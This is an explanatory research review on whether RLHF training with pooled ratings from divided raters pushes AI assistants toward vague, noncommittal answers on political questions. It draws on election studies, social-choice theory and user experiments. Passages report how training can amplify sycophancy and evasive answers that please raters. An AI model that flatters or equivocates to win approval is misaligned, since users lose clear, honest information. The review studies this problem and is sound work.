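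Voters in Tiemann's experiments gave their distance from a party the same weight whether the party was evasive or stated a range. This suggests that they disliked what evasion implied about the party's integrity or competence more than the risk of an unwelcome policy, though Tiemann cautions that the design can't fully separate the two. The first explanation fits with other research. Some studies link ambiguous politicians with incompetence and inexperience, according to a summary from the London School of Economics.

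The kind of vagueness matters too. Lefevere's *Is there clarity in ambiguity?* (2024), a review of 103 studies, separates playing down an issue, being vague about it and being inconsistent, and finds that most studies look at only one of the three.

In Nasr's *Varieties of Ambiguity* (2023), as Tiemann describes it, about 22,000 people in 14 European countries read party statements on European integration that were vague, ambivalent, negative or a change from the party's earlier position. Unclear statements could win votes in many contexts, though the effect depended on the type of statement and the electoral context. Nasr's participants read the parties' own statements rather than a description that pointed out the evasion, as Tiemann's did.

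This difference probably matters, because voters don't always notice vagueness. According to research described by the University of Mannheim, voters tend to recognise silence and internal contradictions as unclear, but often miss empty phrases such as "We need to address the issue." Voters need some knowledge of the topic to notice these phrases, though a rival can also point them out. Gary Hart did well with vague promises in the 1984 Democratic primaries until Walter Mondale asked him "Where's the beef?" in a televised debate.

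### Parties in real elections

Conclusions about whether vagueness helps real parties depend partly on how researchers measure it. Somer-Topcu used surveys from nine Western European countries in which voters placed parties on a left-right scale, and took disagreement about a party's position as a sign that the party was appealing broadly. The disagreement score is 0 if every voter puts the party at the same point and 1 if voters' placements are spread evenly across the scale.

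Across 241 changes in vote share, parties did better when disagreement about them rose. An increase of 0.1 in the disagreement score went with a gain of about 2.3 percentage points, which is sizeable compared with the average change of 3.3 points in either direction. A one-point move towards the centre went with a loss of 2.4 percentage points. Voters also placed parties with a broad appeal closer to themselves than experts' placements would suggest.

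But a broad appeal need not be vague. Before the 2006 election, Sweden's Moderate Party moved to the centre on economic policy but stayed on the right on energy. Its disagreement score rose from 0.21 to 0.3, its vote share rose by 11 points, and it formed the government. Voters could have known where it stood on both issues and still disagreed about whether it was a party of the right. Somer-Topcu also counts tailoring, or sending different messages to different groups, as a broad appeal. The results are therefore better evidence that offering something to everyone wins votes than that vagueness does.

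Cause and effect could also run the other way. A party that becomes popular for some other reason, such as a new leader, will attract people with a wider range of views. If they each assume that the party agrees with them, disagreement about its position will rise because it gained votes. Somer-Topcu controls for economic growth, being in government and lasting differences between parties, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

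*Party ambiguity and individual preferences* reaches the opposite conclusion from election data in eight Western European democracies. It measures ambiguity separately for each individual and finds that people, especially those very interested in politics, like ambiguous parties less. The causation could run the other way, though, since people might find a party clear because they already like it and follow it closely.

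In *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition*, Bräuninger and Giger (2018) measured ambiguity by the mix of left-wing and right-wing language in 321 party platforms from 14 Western European democracies, rather than by voters' impressions. Parties further from the centre had more ambiguous platforms. They argue that these parties' leaders have to satisfy both their core supporters and a more moderate public, so a platform that mixes left-wing and right-wing language lets each group believe the leader is on its side, even if both groups are risk-averse.

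The study shows which parties blur their positions, but not whether this gains them votes. It would also miss parties that stayed silent or used empty phrases. Bräuninger and Giger note a puzzling finding by Ezrow, Homola and Tavits (2014) that voters see extreme parties as clearer than centrist ones. A measure based on voters' impressions could therefore rank the same parties in the opposite order.

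Parties can also be clear about one issue and vague about another. According to Rovny and Polk (2018), Rovny's *Who emphasizes and who blurs?* (2012) argues that parties take clear stands on the issues central to their identity and blur others to hide how far they are from some of their voters. *Where do radical right parties stand?* (Rovny, 2012) applies this to radical right parties, which blur their economic positions. Bräuninger and Giger cite Rovny's work as evidence that blurring can win votes, but have doubts about the expert surveys it relies on. Experts may disagree about a small party's position because it is blurred or because they know little about the party.

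### Conditions to test on users

Researchers could check whether the same conditions apply to assistants by asking users about their views and then having them choose between a vague answer and a clear one. If users behave like voters, the vague answer should do better when:

- The clear answer is one the user disagrees with. A tenant who wants rent control should prefer a vague answer to a clear "no", but not to a clear "yes".
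- The vague answer still narrows down the options. "The city should limit rent increases", without a figure, should do better than "rent control is a complex issue".
- The user is unsure of their own view or doesn't mind risk. Researchers should measure both before showing any answers, and should expect modest effects.
- The user thinks the assistant shares their outlook. After reading a vague answer, such users should place the assistant's position closer to their own than other users do.
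- The user doesn't notice the vagueness. Pointing out that an answer takes no position should lower its rating, and users who know the topic well should mark it down without being told.
- The user doesn't see the vagueness as evasive. The same answer should do better if users believe that the assistant is keeping an open mind than if they believe it is avoiding the question.

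## Does pooling the ratings of people who disagree favour vague answers?

Pooled ratings favour a vague answer if people on both sides of a dispute would rather have it than a coin flip between their own side's answer and the other side's. They also favour any other answer that both sides can accept, including a clear or well-calibrated one. Disagreement among raters therefore pushes an assistant towards the middle, but whether it also becomes vague depends on how raters judge vague answers.

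### What one score learns from divided raters

Researchers usually describe a single rater with the same formula that the reward model uses. It is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If an answer $a$ is worth $u(a)$ to a rater, the chance that this rater chooses $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

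where $\beta$ is the rater's sensitivity, or how reliably they choose the answer they value more. If $\beta$ is 0, the rater chooses at random. If $\beta$ is 2, a rater who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 88% of the time.

The reward model fits this formula to everybody's choices as if one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a single set of scores can't reproduce the preferences of several types of user. Fitting a single set therefore means combining those preferences in some way.

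*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a reward model combines the ratings of people who disagree. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is. It proves that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. For an assistant's answers, the Borda count is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

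The proof is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all raters who choose $a$ over $b$. Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. If the left side were smaller, raising $r_a$ would improve the fit. Every answer faces the same opponents (a comparison with itself counts as a tie), so the left side is larger for answers with higher scores. An answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

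The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score all answers to all questions with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. Ratings on one topic can also affect scores on another. If raters like caveats in medical answers, for example, the reward model might also give higher scores to caveats about rent control.

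The Borda count favours answers that few people mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this with options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the raters valued an option of 0.8 or more at twice its number, and the rest valued it at nothing. Each option's average value therefore equalled its number. But option 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons, while option 0.9 wins only 50%, because half the raters reject it almost every time. The trained reward model closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value. Halpern and colleagues mention an old complaint that the Borda count can favour "bland responses" over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

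### Two groups rate the rent-control answers

Suppose half the raters are tenants who want the assistant to say "yes" to rent control, and half are landlords who want it to say "no". Each rater values their own side's answer at 1, the other side's at 0 and the vague answer at $v$. Every rater has a sensitivity of 2.

If $v$ is 0.7, tenants choose the vague answer over "yes" 35% of the time and landlords do so 80% of the time, so the vague answer wins 58% of these comparisons overall. If $v$ is 0.3, the figures are 20% and 65%, and it wins 42%. It wins exactly half when $v$ is 0.5, and more than half when $v$ is higher. Comparisons with "no" give the same results with the groups swapped.

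| | Equal groups, $v$ = 0.7 | Equal groups, $v$ = 0.3 | 70% tenants, $v$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer's win rate against "yes" | 58% | 42% | 49% |
| Vague answer's win rate against "no" | 58% | 42% | 67% |
| Borda count of the vague answer | 57.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Borda count of "yes" | 46.1% | 53.9% | 58.2% |
| Borda count of "no" | 46.1% | 53.9% | 34.0% |

The vague answer does well when $v$ is 0.7 because landlords strongly prefer it to "yes", while tenants only mildly prefer "yes" to it. Raters are more consistent when they feel strongly, so the landlords' votes are less divided. The vague answer's advantage exists only because people are inconsistent when they choose between answers they like almost equally. If all raters reliably chose the answer they valued more, the two answers would tie whatever the value of $v$. At a sensitivity of 10, the vague answer wins only 52%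 of comparisons.

A large enough majority also removes the vague answer's advantage. When 70% of raters are tenants, "yes" narrowly beats the vague answer, both head to head and on the Borda count. At 68%, the two methods pick different winners. "Yes" wins 50.2% of its comparisons with the vague answer and easily beats "no", but the vague answer has the higher Borda count, 57.8% against 57.0%. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), passing over an option that beats every other head to head is a well-known fault of the Borda count. Whether it is a fault here is debatable, since the vague answer is worth slightly more to the average rater (0.70 against 0.68).

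The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. In the example with 70% tenants, adding a second "no", worded differently, gives the vague answer a Borda count of 60.8% and "yes" 60.5%. The vague answer now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Raters prefer the vague answer to "no" more often than they prefer "yes" to "no", and the second "no" adds more of these comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that language models naturally produce many near-copies of an answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which would mostly undo this effect.

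Some raters may want a straight answer, whichever side it takes. Suppose a third group values either clear answer at 1 and the vague one at 0, while the remaining raters are half tenants and half landlords, with $v$ at 0.7. The vague answer loses its advantage once this third group makes up 17% of raters. At 20%, the vague answer wins 48.6% of comparisons. A milder dislike of evasion has the same effect if it is widespread. If every tenant and landlord valued the vague answer 0.2 lower because of it, $v$ would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and the advantage would be gone. German voters' reaction to evasive parties in Tiemann's study suggests this penalty could be large.

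These calculations don't require the middle answer to be vague. If both groups valued the calibrated answer at 0.75, it would beat the vague answer in 52% of comparisons and each one-sided answer in 60%. The vague answer needs some further advantage over it. The calibrated answer might tell both groups something they don't want to hear, with landlords reading about lower rents and tenants about reduced construction. If this lowered its value to 0.6 for both groups, the vague answer would beat it 55% of the time because people dislike unwelcome facts.

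### A compromise or a gamble

The value of $v$ depends partly on how raters interpret the vague answer. We can place "yes" and "no" at opposite ends of a line, with a moderate cap on rent increases halfway between them. Some raters may take the vague answer as support for something moderate and value it as they would the cap. If a rater's loss grows with the square of distance, the loss at the halfway position is a quarter of the loss at the opposite end, so $v$ is 0.75. If loss grows with the square root of distance, the halfway loss is 71% of the loss at the opposite end, and $v$ is 0.29.

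Other raters may think that the assistant, if pressed, would be equally likely to say "yes" or "no". For them, a vague answer is a lottery like the one in Shepsle's theory. An even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.5 whichever way losses grow, so the vague answer ties with both one-sided answers. The rater's attitude to risk matters when the alternative is a clear moderate answer.

| Rater's loss | Value of a halfway position | Vague answer read as a compromise, against a one-sided answer | Vague answer read as a gamble, against a clear moderate answer |
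|---|---|---|---|
| Distance squared (risk-averse) | 0.75 | wins 60% | wins 38% |
| Distance | 0.5 | wins 50% | wins 50% |
| Square root of distance (risk-acceptant) | 0.29 | wins 42% | wins 60% |

Risk-averse raters favour a vague answer if they see it as a compromise, while risk-acceptant raters favour it if they see it as a gamble. The compromise reading seems more natural for an assistant, since no policy follows from its answer. On that reading, if raters are slightly risk-averse, as voters seem to be, their risk aversion would help vague answers beat one-sided ones, even though it makes vague candidates unattractive to voters. But it would help a clear moderate answer just as much, so the pressure is towards moderation, as in the median voter result.

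### From a small edge to a habit

With equal groups and $v$ at 0.7, the reward model scores the vague answer 0.32 points above the others, and optimisation will amplify that gap. Suppose the assistant starts out giving all three answers equally often, and the penalty weight is again 0.1. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/0.1}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

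| Raters | Vague answer's win rate against a one-sided answer | Share of vague answers before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, $v$ = 0.7 | 58% | 33% | 92% |
| Equal groups, $v$ = 0.55 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| Same as the first row, but with 20% wanting a straight answer | 49% | 33% | 23% |
| Equal groups, $v$ = 0.3 | 42% | 33% | 2% |

Small differences in raters' tastes can therefore produce very different assistants, and optimisation can remove vagueness as easily as spread it. With 70% tenants and $v$ at 0.7, the trained assistant says "yes" 52% of the time and gives the vague answer 48% of the time. It says "no", the answer wanted by the landlords who make up the other 30% of raters, less than 0.1% of the time.

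Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers have the behaviour, training changes that share by

$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{m}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/0.1}$ among answers with the behaviour, $m_0$ is the average among answers without it, and $m$ is the average over all answers (0.1 is the penalty weight used here). If the starting model never gives vague answers, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify. But in the first row of the table, a starting share of just 1% would grow to 19%.

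Because the averages use exponentials, a few answers with very high scores can dominate them. Strong optimisation could therefore make an assistant vaguer if the highest-scoring answers were vague, even if vague answers usually scored slightly lower than clear ones.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. This method ignores the size of the gap between scores. If a third of an assistant's answers are vague and vague answers score even slightly higher than the others, picking the best of four makes 80% of the answers the user sees vague. Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, and found that gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

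Some exaggeration may happen even before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers collect several judgments of each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. With enough raters per comparison, a 58% preference for the vague answer would become unanimous in the reward model's training data.

### Making the disagreement visible

A single score can't show whether an answer is mediocre to everyone or loved by half the raters and hated by the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to give each answer a range of possible values instead of one number. In one version, the model learns a mean and a variance for each answer. In another, it learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. An answer that divides raters should get a wide spread, even if the developer never recorded who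 gave which rating.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard a rater had used. To measure the disagreement, they calculated $r^2$, the share of variation in value that comes from differences between the answers rather than from hidden context. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two standards. A developer could calculate $r^2$ for political questions in the same way.

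The researchers also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by a value near the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts (66% against 68%).

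The same caution would be a mistake on rent control. "Yes" and "no" are each worth 0 to half the raters, while the vague answer is worth $v$ to everyone. A developer who judges each answer by its worst value would choose the vague one even if $v$ is 0.3 and raters would be happier, on average, with either clear answer. Distributional preference learning can help a developer find the questions that divide people, but training an assistant to avoid disagreement would make it vaguer.

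### How much do divided users lose?

Pooling ratings can also favour a vague answer that serves users worse on average. Suppose one user in five has an urgent decision to make and values a clear answer at 1 and a vague one at 0. The other four value the clear answer at 0 and the vague one at 0.2. The clear answer is worth more on average (0.20 against 0.16), but at a sensitivity of 2 the vague one wins 50.3% of comparisons. At a sensitivity of 10 it wins 70%, because the four users express their mild preference more reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-admissions assistant. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

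Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by what they call distortion. This is the average value to users of the best possible assistant, divided by the average value of the trained one, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what they could have had. They prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

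when there are many possible answers. This is 1.31 at a sensitivity of 2, and about 5 at a sensitivity of 10. RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model does worse than this, but its distortion is never more than the square of this number, which is 1.72 at a sensitivity of 2.

Gölz and colleagues found that, with the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In their example, raters mostly compare either answer A or answer B with a third answer, which is popular but which the starting model hardly ever writes. Most people get a little value from A and none from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Because the minority sometimes picks B over the popular answer, B ends up with a higher score than A. The penalty prevents the model from switching to the popular answer, so training settles on B, which almost nobody wants.

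Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores, and showed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people rated and the answers the starting model writes. Without a mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor. Some loss is unavoidable when there is a mismatch, but the paper's summary for general readers calls it "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

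The two papers, which share an author in Nika Haghtalab, are compatible because Gölz and colleagues left open the case without a mismatch. In practice, developers should collect ratings on answers from the model they are about to train, and be wary of reusing ratings of another model's answers.

Low distortion doesn't rule out vagueness, though. Distortion is measured against raters' own preferences, so with equal groups and $v$ at 0.7, the vague answer counts as the best single answer. If raters prefer a vague answer to a more informative one, a method with no distortion will give them the vague one.

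### Other ways to combine ratings

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers many alternatives to the Borda count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three voting methods each elect a different option. Six voters rank option C first and only four rank it last, and C wins under the Borda count. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices, eliminates C first and elects A. A third method, based on head-to-head results, elects B.

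Like C, a vague answer is likely to be many people's second choice and few people's first. Instant runoff would usually eliminate it, but raters would have to rank several answers instead of comparing two.

Nash learning from human feedback keeps the usual comparisons but drops the single score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training for the worst-off group. The table applies these rules to the rent-control example, assuming plenty of ratings and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

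| Rule | Equal groups, $v$ = 0.7 | Equal groups, $v$ = 0.3 | 70% tenants, $v$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (ordinary RLHF) | Vague | "Yes" and "no" tie | "Yes" |
| Nash learning | Vague | Any mix of "yes" and "no" | "Yes" |
| Worst-off group | Vague | "Yes" and "no" equally often | Vague |
| Instant runoff | "Yes" and "no" tie | "Yes" and "no" tie | "Yes" |

Nash learning would do little to reduce vagueness, and protecting the worst-off group could make it more common. Group size doesn't affect which answer best protects the worst-off group, so the vague answer would be chosen even if 95% of raters were tenants. Fairness to minorities can therefore conflict with clarity when everyone has to get the same answer.

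Developers could also ask each rater for more than one comparison. With only one per person, they can't tell raters who don't care from raters who are evenly and bitterly divided, because "yes" wins half the time in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. A developer with that information could choose openly between the majority's answer and a compromise.

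The assistant could also pick more than one winning answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a few answers that together represent what people want and listing them in a single reply, which would look much like the balanced answer on rent control. Another option is to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for this and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. It reduced distortion in the worst-served group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. On rent control, telling tenants "yes" and landlords "no" would be worth 1 to everybody, which no vague answer can match. But this is tailoring, which is harmless for coffee and may not be for politics.

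### Where the comparison with candidates fails

Models of elections are a useful source of hypotheses about assistants, but the two situations differ in several ways.

- Nobody takes office afterwards. People who vote for a vague candidate will have to live with whatever policy the candidate chooses. A user who gets a vague answer can ask a follow-up question, or ignore it.
- An assistant has no need for a free hand. Aragonès and Neeman, and Alesina and Cukierman, explain vagueness by what politicians want to do once elected. Training on ratings has no equivalent, so only the theories about how voters judge candidates carry over.
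- The user chooses the subject. Page's candidates avoid divisive issues by talking about something else, but an assistant that replied to a question about rent control by praising prosperity would obviously be dodging it.
- A narrow defeat costs an answer very little. A candidate with 49% of the vote loses the election, while an answer that wins 49% of its comparisons with the leading answer can remain almost as common as the leader.
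- The alternatives are almost unlimited. Elections have a few candidates, whose records limit what they can credibly promise. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, an assistant's possible answers form a vast space, and the model changes as the developer collects more ratings. A clear answer that beats the vague one probably exists, but ratings can only reward it if the model writes it and somebody compares the two.
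- No rival points out the vagueness. Walter Mondale could ask Gary Hart where the beef was, but the other answer on a rater's screen can only show by contrast what the vague one leaves out.
- Raters may not be the people the assistant serves. Paid annotators don't have to act on the answers they read. They may be more patient with a vague reply than a tenant who needs to decide how to vote, so the value of $v$ in the ratings could be higher than its value among users.

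## Do users prefer answers that take no side?

Whether pooled ratings favour vague answers depends largely on $v$, the value a rater places on an answer that takes no side. It could be high for any of these reasons:

- People like balance. They want to see the arguments on each side, even if they already have a view.
- People like vagueness. They would rather have a reply that says little than one that sets out the arguments.
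- People dislike the other side's answer. A neutral reply pleases them only because it isn't the reply they oppose.

If users prefer neutral answers because they like balance, their ratings would reward detailed answers. If instead they dislike answers that favor the other side, their ratings would reward any neutral answer, and whether detailed or vague ones became more common would depend on what users think of vagueness.

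### Less slant or more ambivalence?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, who compared the models head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

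The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, and people, especially Republicans, saw them as less slanted. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in the future.

The instruction made the answers both less favourable to Democrats and more ambivalent, and Republicans may have welcomed either change. If people liked ambivalence for its own sake, Democrats should have liked the models more too, but the increase in intended use that the researchers highlight is among Republicans. That fits better with people disliking answers that favour the other party.

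Slant also differs from approval. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a refusal can be free of slant without pleasing anybody, and they define neutrality by approval instead.

### Neutrality as approval from both sides

The definition comes from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), which first rejects a simpler one, that a neutral assistant never changes anybody's mind. An assistant trained to leave opinions unchanged might learn to hide good arguments or even lie. The vague answer on rent control would probably meet the simpler definition, because it gives a reader no reason to think anything new.

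Stray proposed "maximum equal approval" instead. The idea resembles Wikipedia's rule that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ gets from each side. The first step is to discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap in approval:

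$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Suppose both sides give a vague answer 0.50, while a detailed answer gets 0.68 from one side and 0.69 from the other. The vague answer has no gap, but the definition excludes it because both sides rate the detailed answer higher. If both sides gave the vague answer 0.70, it would count as the neutral answer. So the definition excludes vague answers only if people dislike them.

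The wording of the question asked of users matters. Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly includes their view, which a vague answer can hardly do. Stray and colleagues mainly report whether people approve of an answer, but they also asked about fairness and inclusion and found that the ratings were correlated.

An obvious objection is that people may approve of false answers. Stray and colleagues study only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side and weak arguments for their own, which would encourage accurate answers, but they have not tested this.

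Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. One suggestion is to choose a number of sides, $k$, and represent every like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. Each side's approval then counts equally, whereas pooled ratings give larger groups more weight.

### Balanced answers against one-sided ones

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they collected ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly loaded, nearly all from Reddit posts. They generated eight answers to each question, each up to about 150 words long. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer opened by acknowledging several perspectives, gave each side a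 short paragraph of equal length, and closed by discussing trade-offs.

Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the neutral answer |
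|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and people who disagreed about policy often agreed about which answers were good.

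These scores give a rough estimate of $v$ for a balanced answer. The rent-control example's scale runs from 0 for the other side's answer to 1 for one's own side's. On that scale, the balanced answer is worth about 0.78 to each group, well above the 0.5 needed to beat one-sided answers when the groups are equal. GPT's default answer would be worth 0.48 to conservatives and 0.89 to liberals. The estimate is rough because average approval is not quite the same as value and nobody in this study compared two answers to the same question.

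People mind seeing the other side's arguments less than they mind not seeing their own. Approval falls by 0.06 when the answer for their side is replaced with a balanced one, which adds the opposing case. It falls by another 0.21 when the balanced answer is replaced with one for the other side, which removes their own case. These figures can't show how much users would approve of a vague answer, because it leaves out both sides' arguments.

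People dislike the other side's view more on some issues than on others. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer on abortion 26% less than the one arguing their side, and liberals approved of the balanced answer on cutting police budgets 14% less. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". But on average, people rated balanced answers at most 2% less fair than one-sided ones. A developer who asks raters which answer is fairer might therefore get more balanced answers than one who asks which they prefer.

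*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 83 people tended to trust a chatbot less if it opposed everything they argued. But after talking to that chatbot, they were also more likely to change their minds in a later discussion with another person. Trust ratings would therefore count against the chatbot that did most to make people reconsider.

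### Would a vague answer have done as well?

Stray and colleagues showed that approval was more even for balanced answers than for one-sided ones. They did not deliberately test vague answers or refusals, and whether detailed answers do better than vague ones remains open.

A language model sorted the participants' comments by their reasons for liking or disliking an answer. Among comments on well-liked default answers, 20% praised the answer for taking a reasoned position instead of equivocating, compared with 26% for one-sided answers and 9% for balanced ones. One person liked a Grok answer on gun control for stating its view straight away "without trying to sugar-coat it".

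When people disliked a balanced answer, they called it generic in 18% of their comments, called it unclear in 20% and complained of false balance in 10%. For disliked default answers, the figures were 15%, 10% and 6%. But people strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of the default ones. So roughly 0.7% of people who read a balanced answer complained that it was generic, compared with 1% of those who read a default one. People do object to empty answers, but these comments can't show how often they would object to a deliberately vague one.

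The same person may also judge a noncommittal reply differently on different days. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated an identical answer more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. One person had asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and received a neutral reply, which they scored 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed suitably balanced the first time and evasive the second, but nobody asked the rater why the scores differed.

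This was one of 44 cases that the researchers chose because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Some of the others had nothing to do with balance, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same "Hi there!" greeting. But if the explanation of the Kanye West ratings is right, $v$ depends partly on what a rater happens to notice. Tiemann's German voters reacted in a similar way when a description called a party unclear.

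### Refusals and expressions of doubt

People dislike getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 AI replies, some true and some false. Some groups saw no refusals, while others saw a few or many, and the refusals came with or without an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers ranked in between, even though participants recognised that they were less accurate.

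People were more satisfied when a system explained its refusals, for example by saying that the available information conflicted, but only if refusals were rare. Refusing some questions didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. People with a strong need for definite answers gave worse ratings overall to systems that refused.

Nahar and colleagues left out questions on politics and religion. People may be more forgiving when an assistant declines to give an opinion than when it declines to state a fact. A refusal is obvious, whereas voters often miss empty phrases. If users miss them too, their dislike of refusals could make assistants vaguer, because a vague reply that seems to address the question would be rated higher than an honest "I'd rather not take a side."

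Expressions of doubt can also reduce people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it, as phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." did in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), cited by Nahar and colleagues. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, note that these phrases also improved people's judgments about which answers were correct. Hosking and colleagues (2024), cited by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

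This is evidence against the idea that ratings always encourage hedging. Raters who mistake confidence for accuracy would favour the clear answer on rent control over both the vague and the calibrated one, which would make the assistant overconfident rather than evasive.

### Vague wording in place of errors

Do and Geyer tested vaguer answers on 148 IBM employees, using short AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the factual claims were false. One group read the original text. For another, they replaced each false claim with a vaguer one that was not wrong. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". A third group read the text with the false claims removed and the gaps marked.

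| Average rating out of 5 | Original | Vague wording | False claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy | 3.22 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Intention to use the system | 2.26 | 2.90 | 2.83 |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.15 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Completeness of the answer | 3.45 | 3.43 | 3.07 |

Vague wording increased trust and made the answers seem more correct. The differences in intended use and in completeness could be due to chance.

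Removing the false claims raised trust just as much, so people were probably rewarding accuracy rather than vagueness. Unlike the vague answer on rent control, the vague wording was also honest, because it kept as much detail as the facts supported. The study doesn't compare vague wording with wording that is both precise and true, which is the comparison that matters for the hypothesis.

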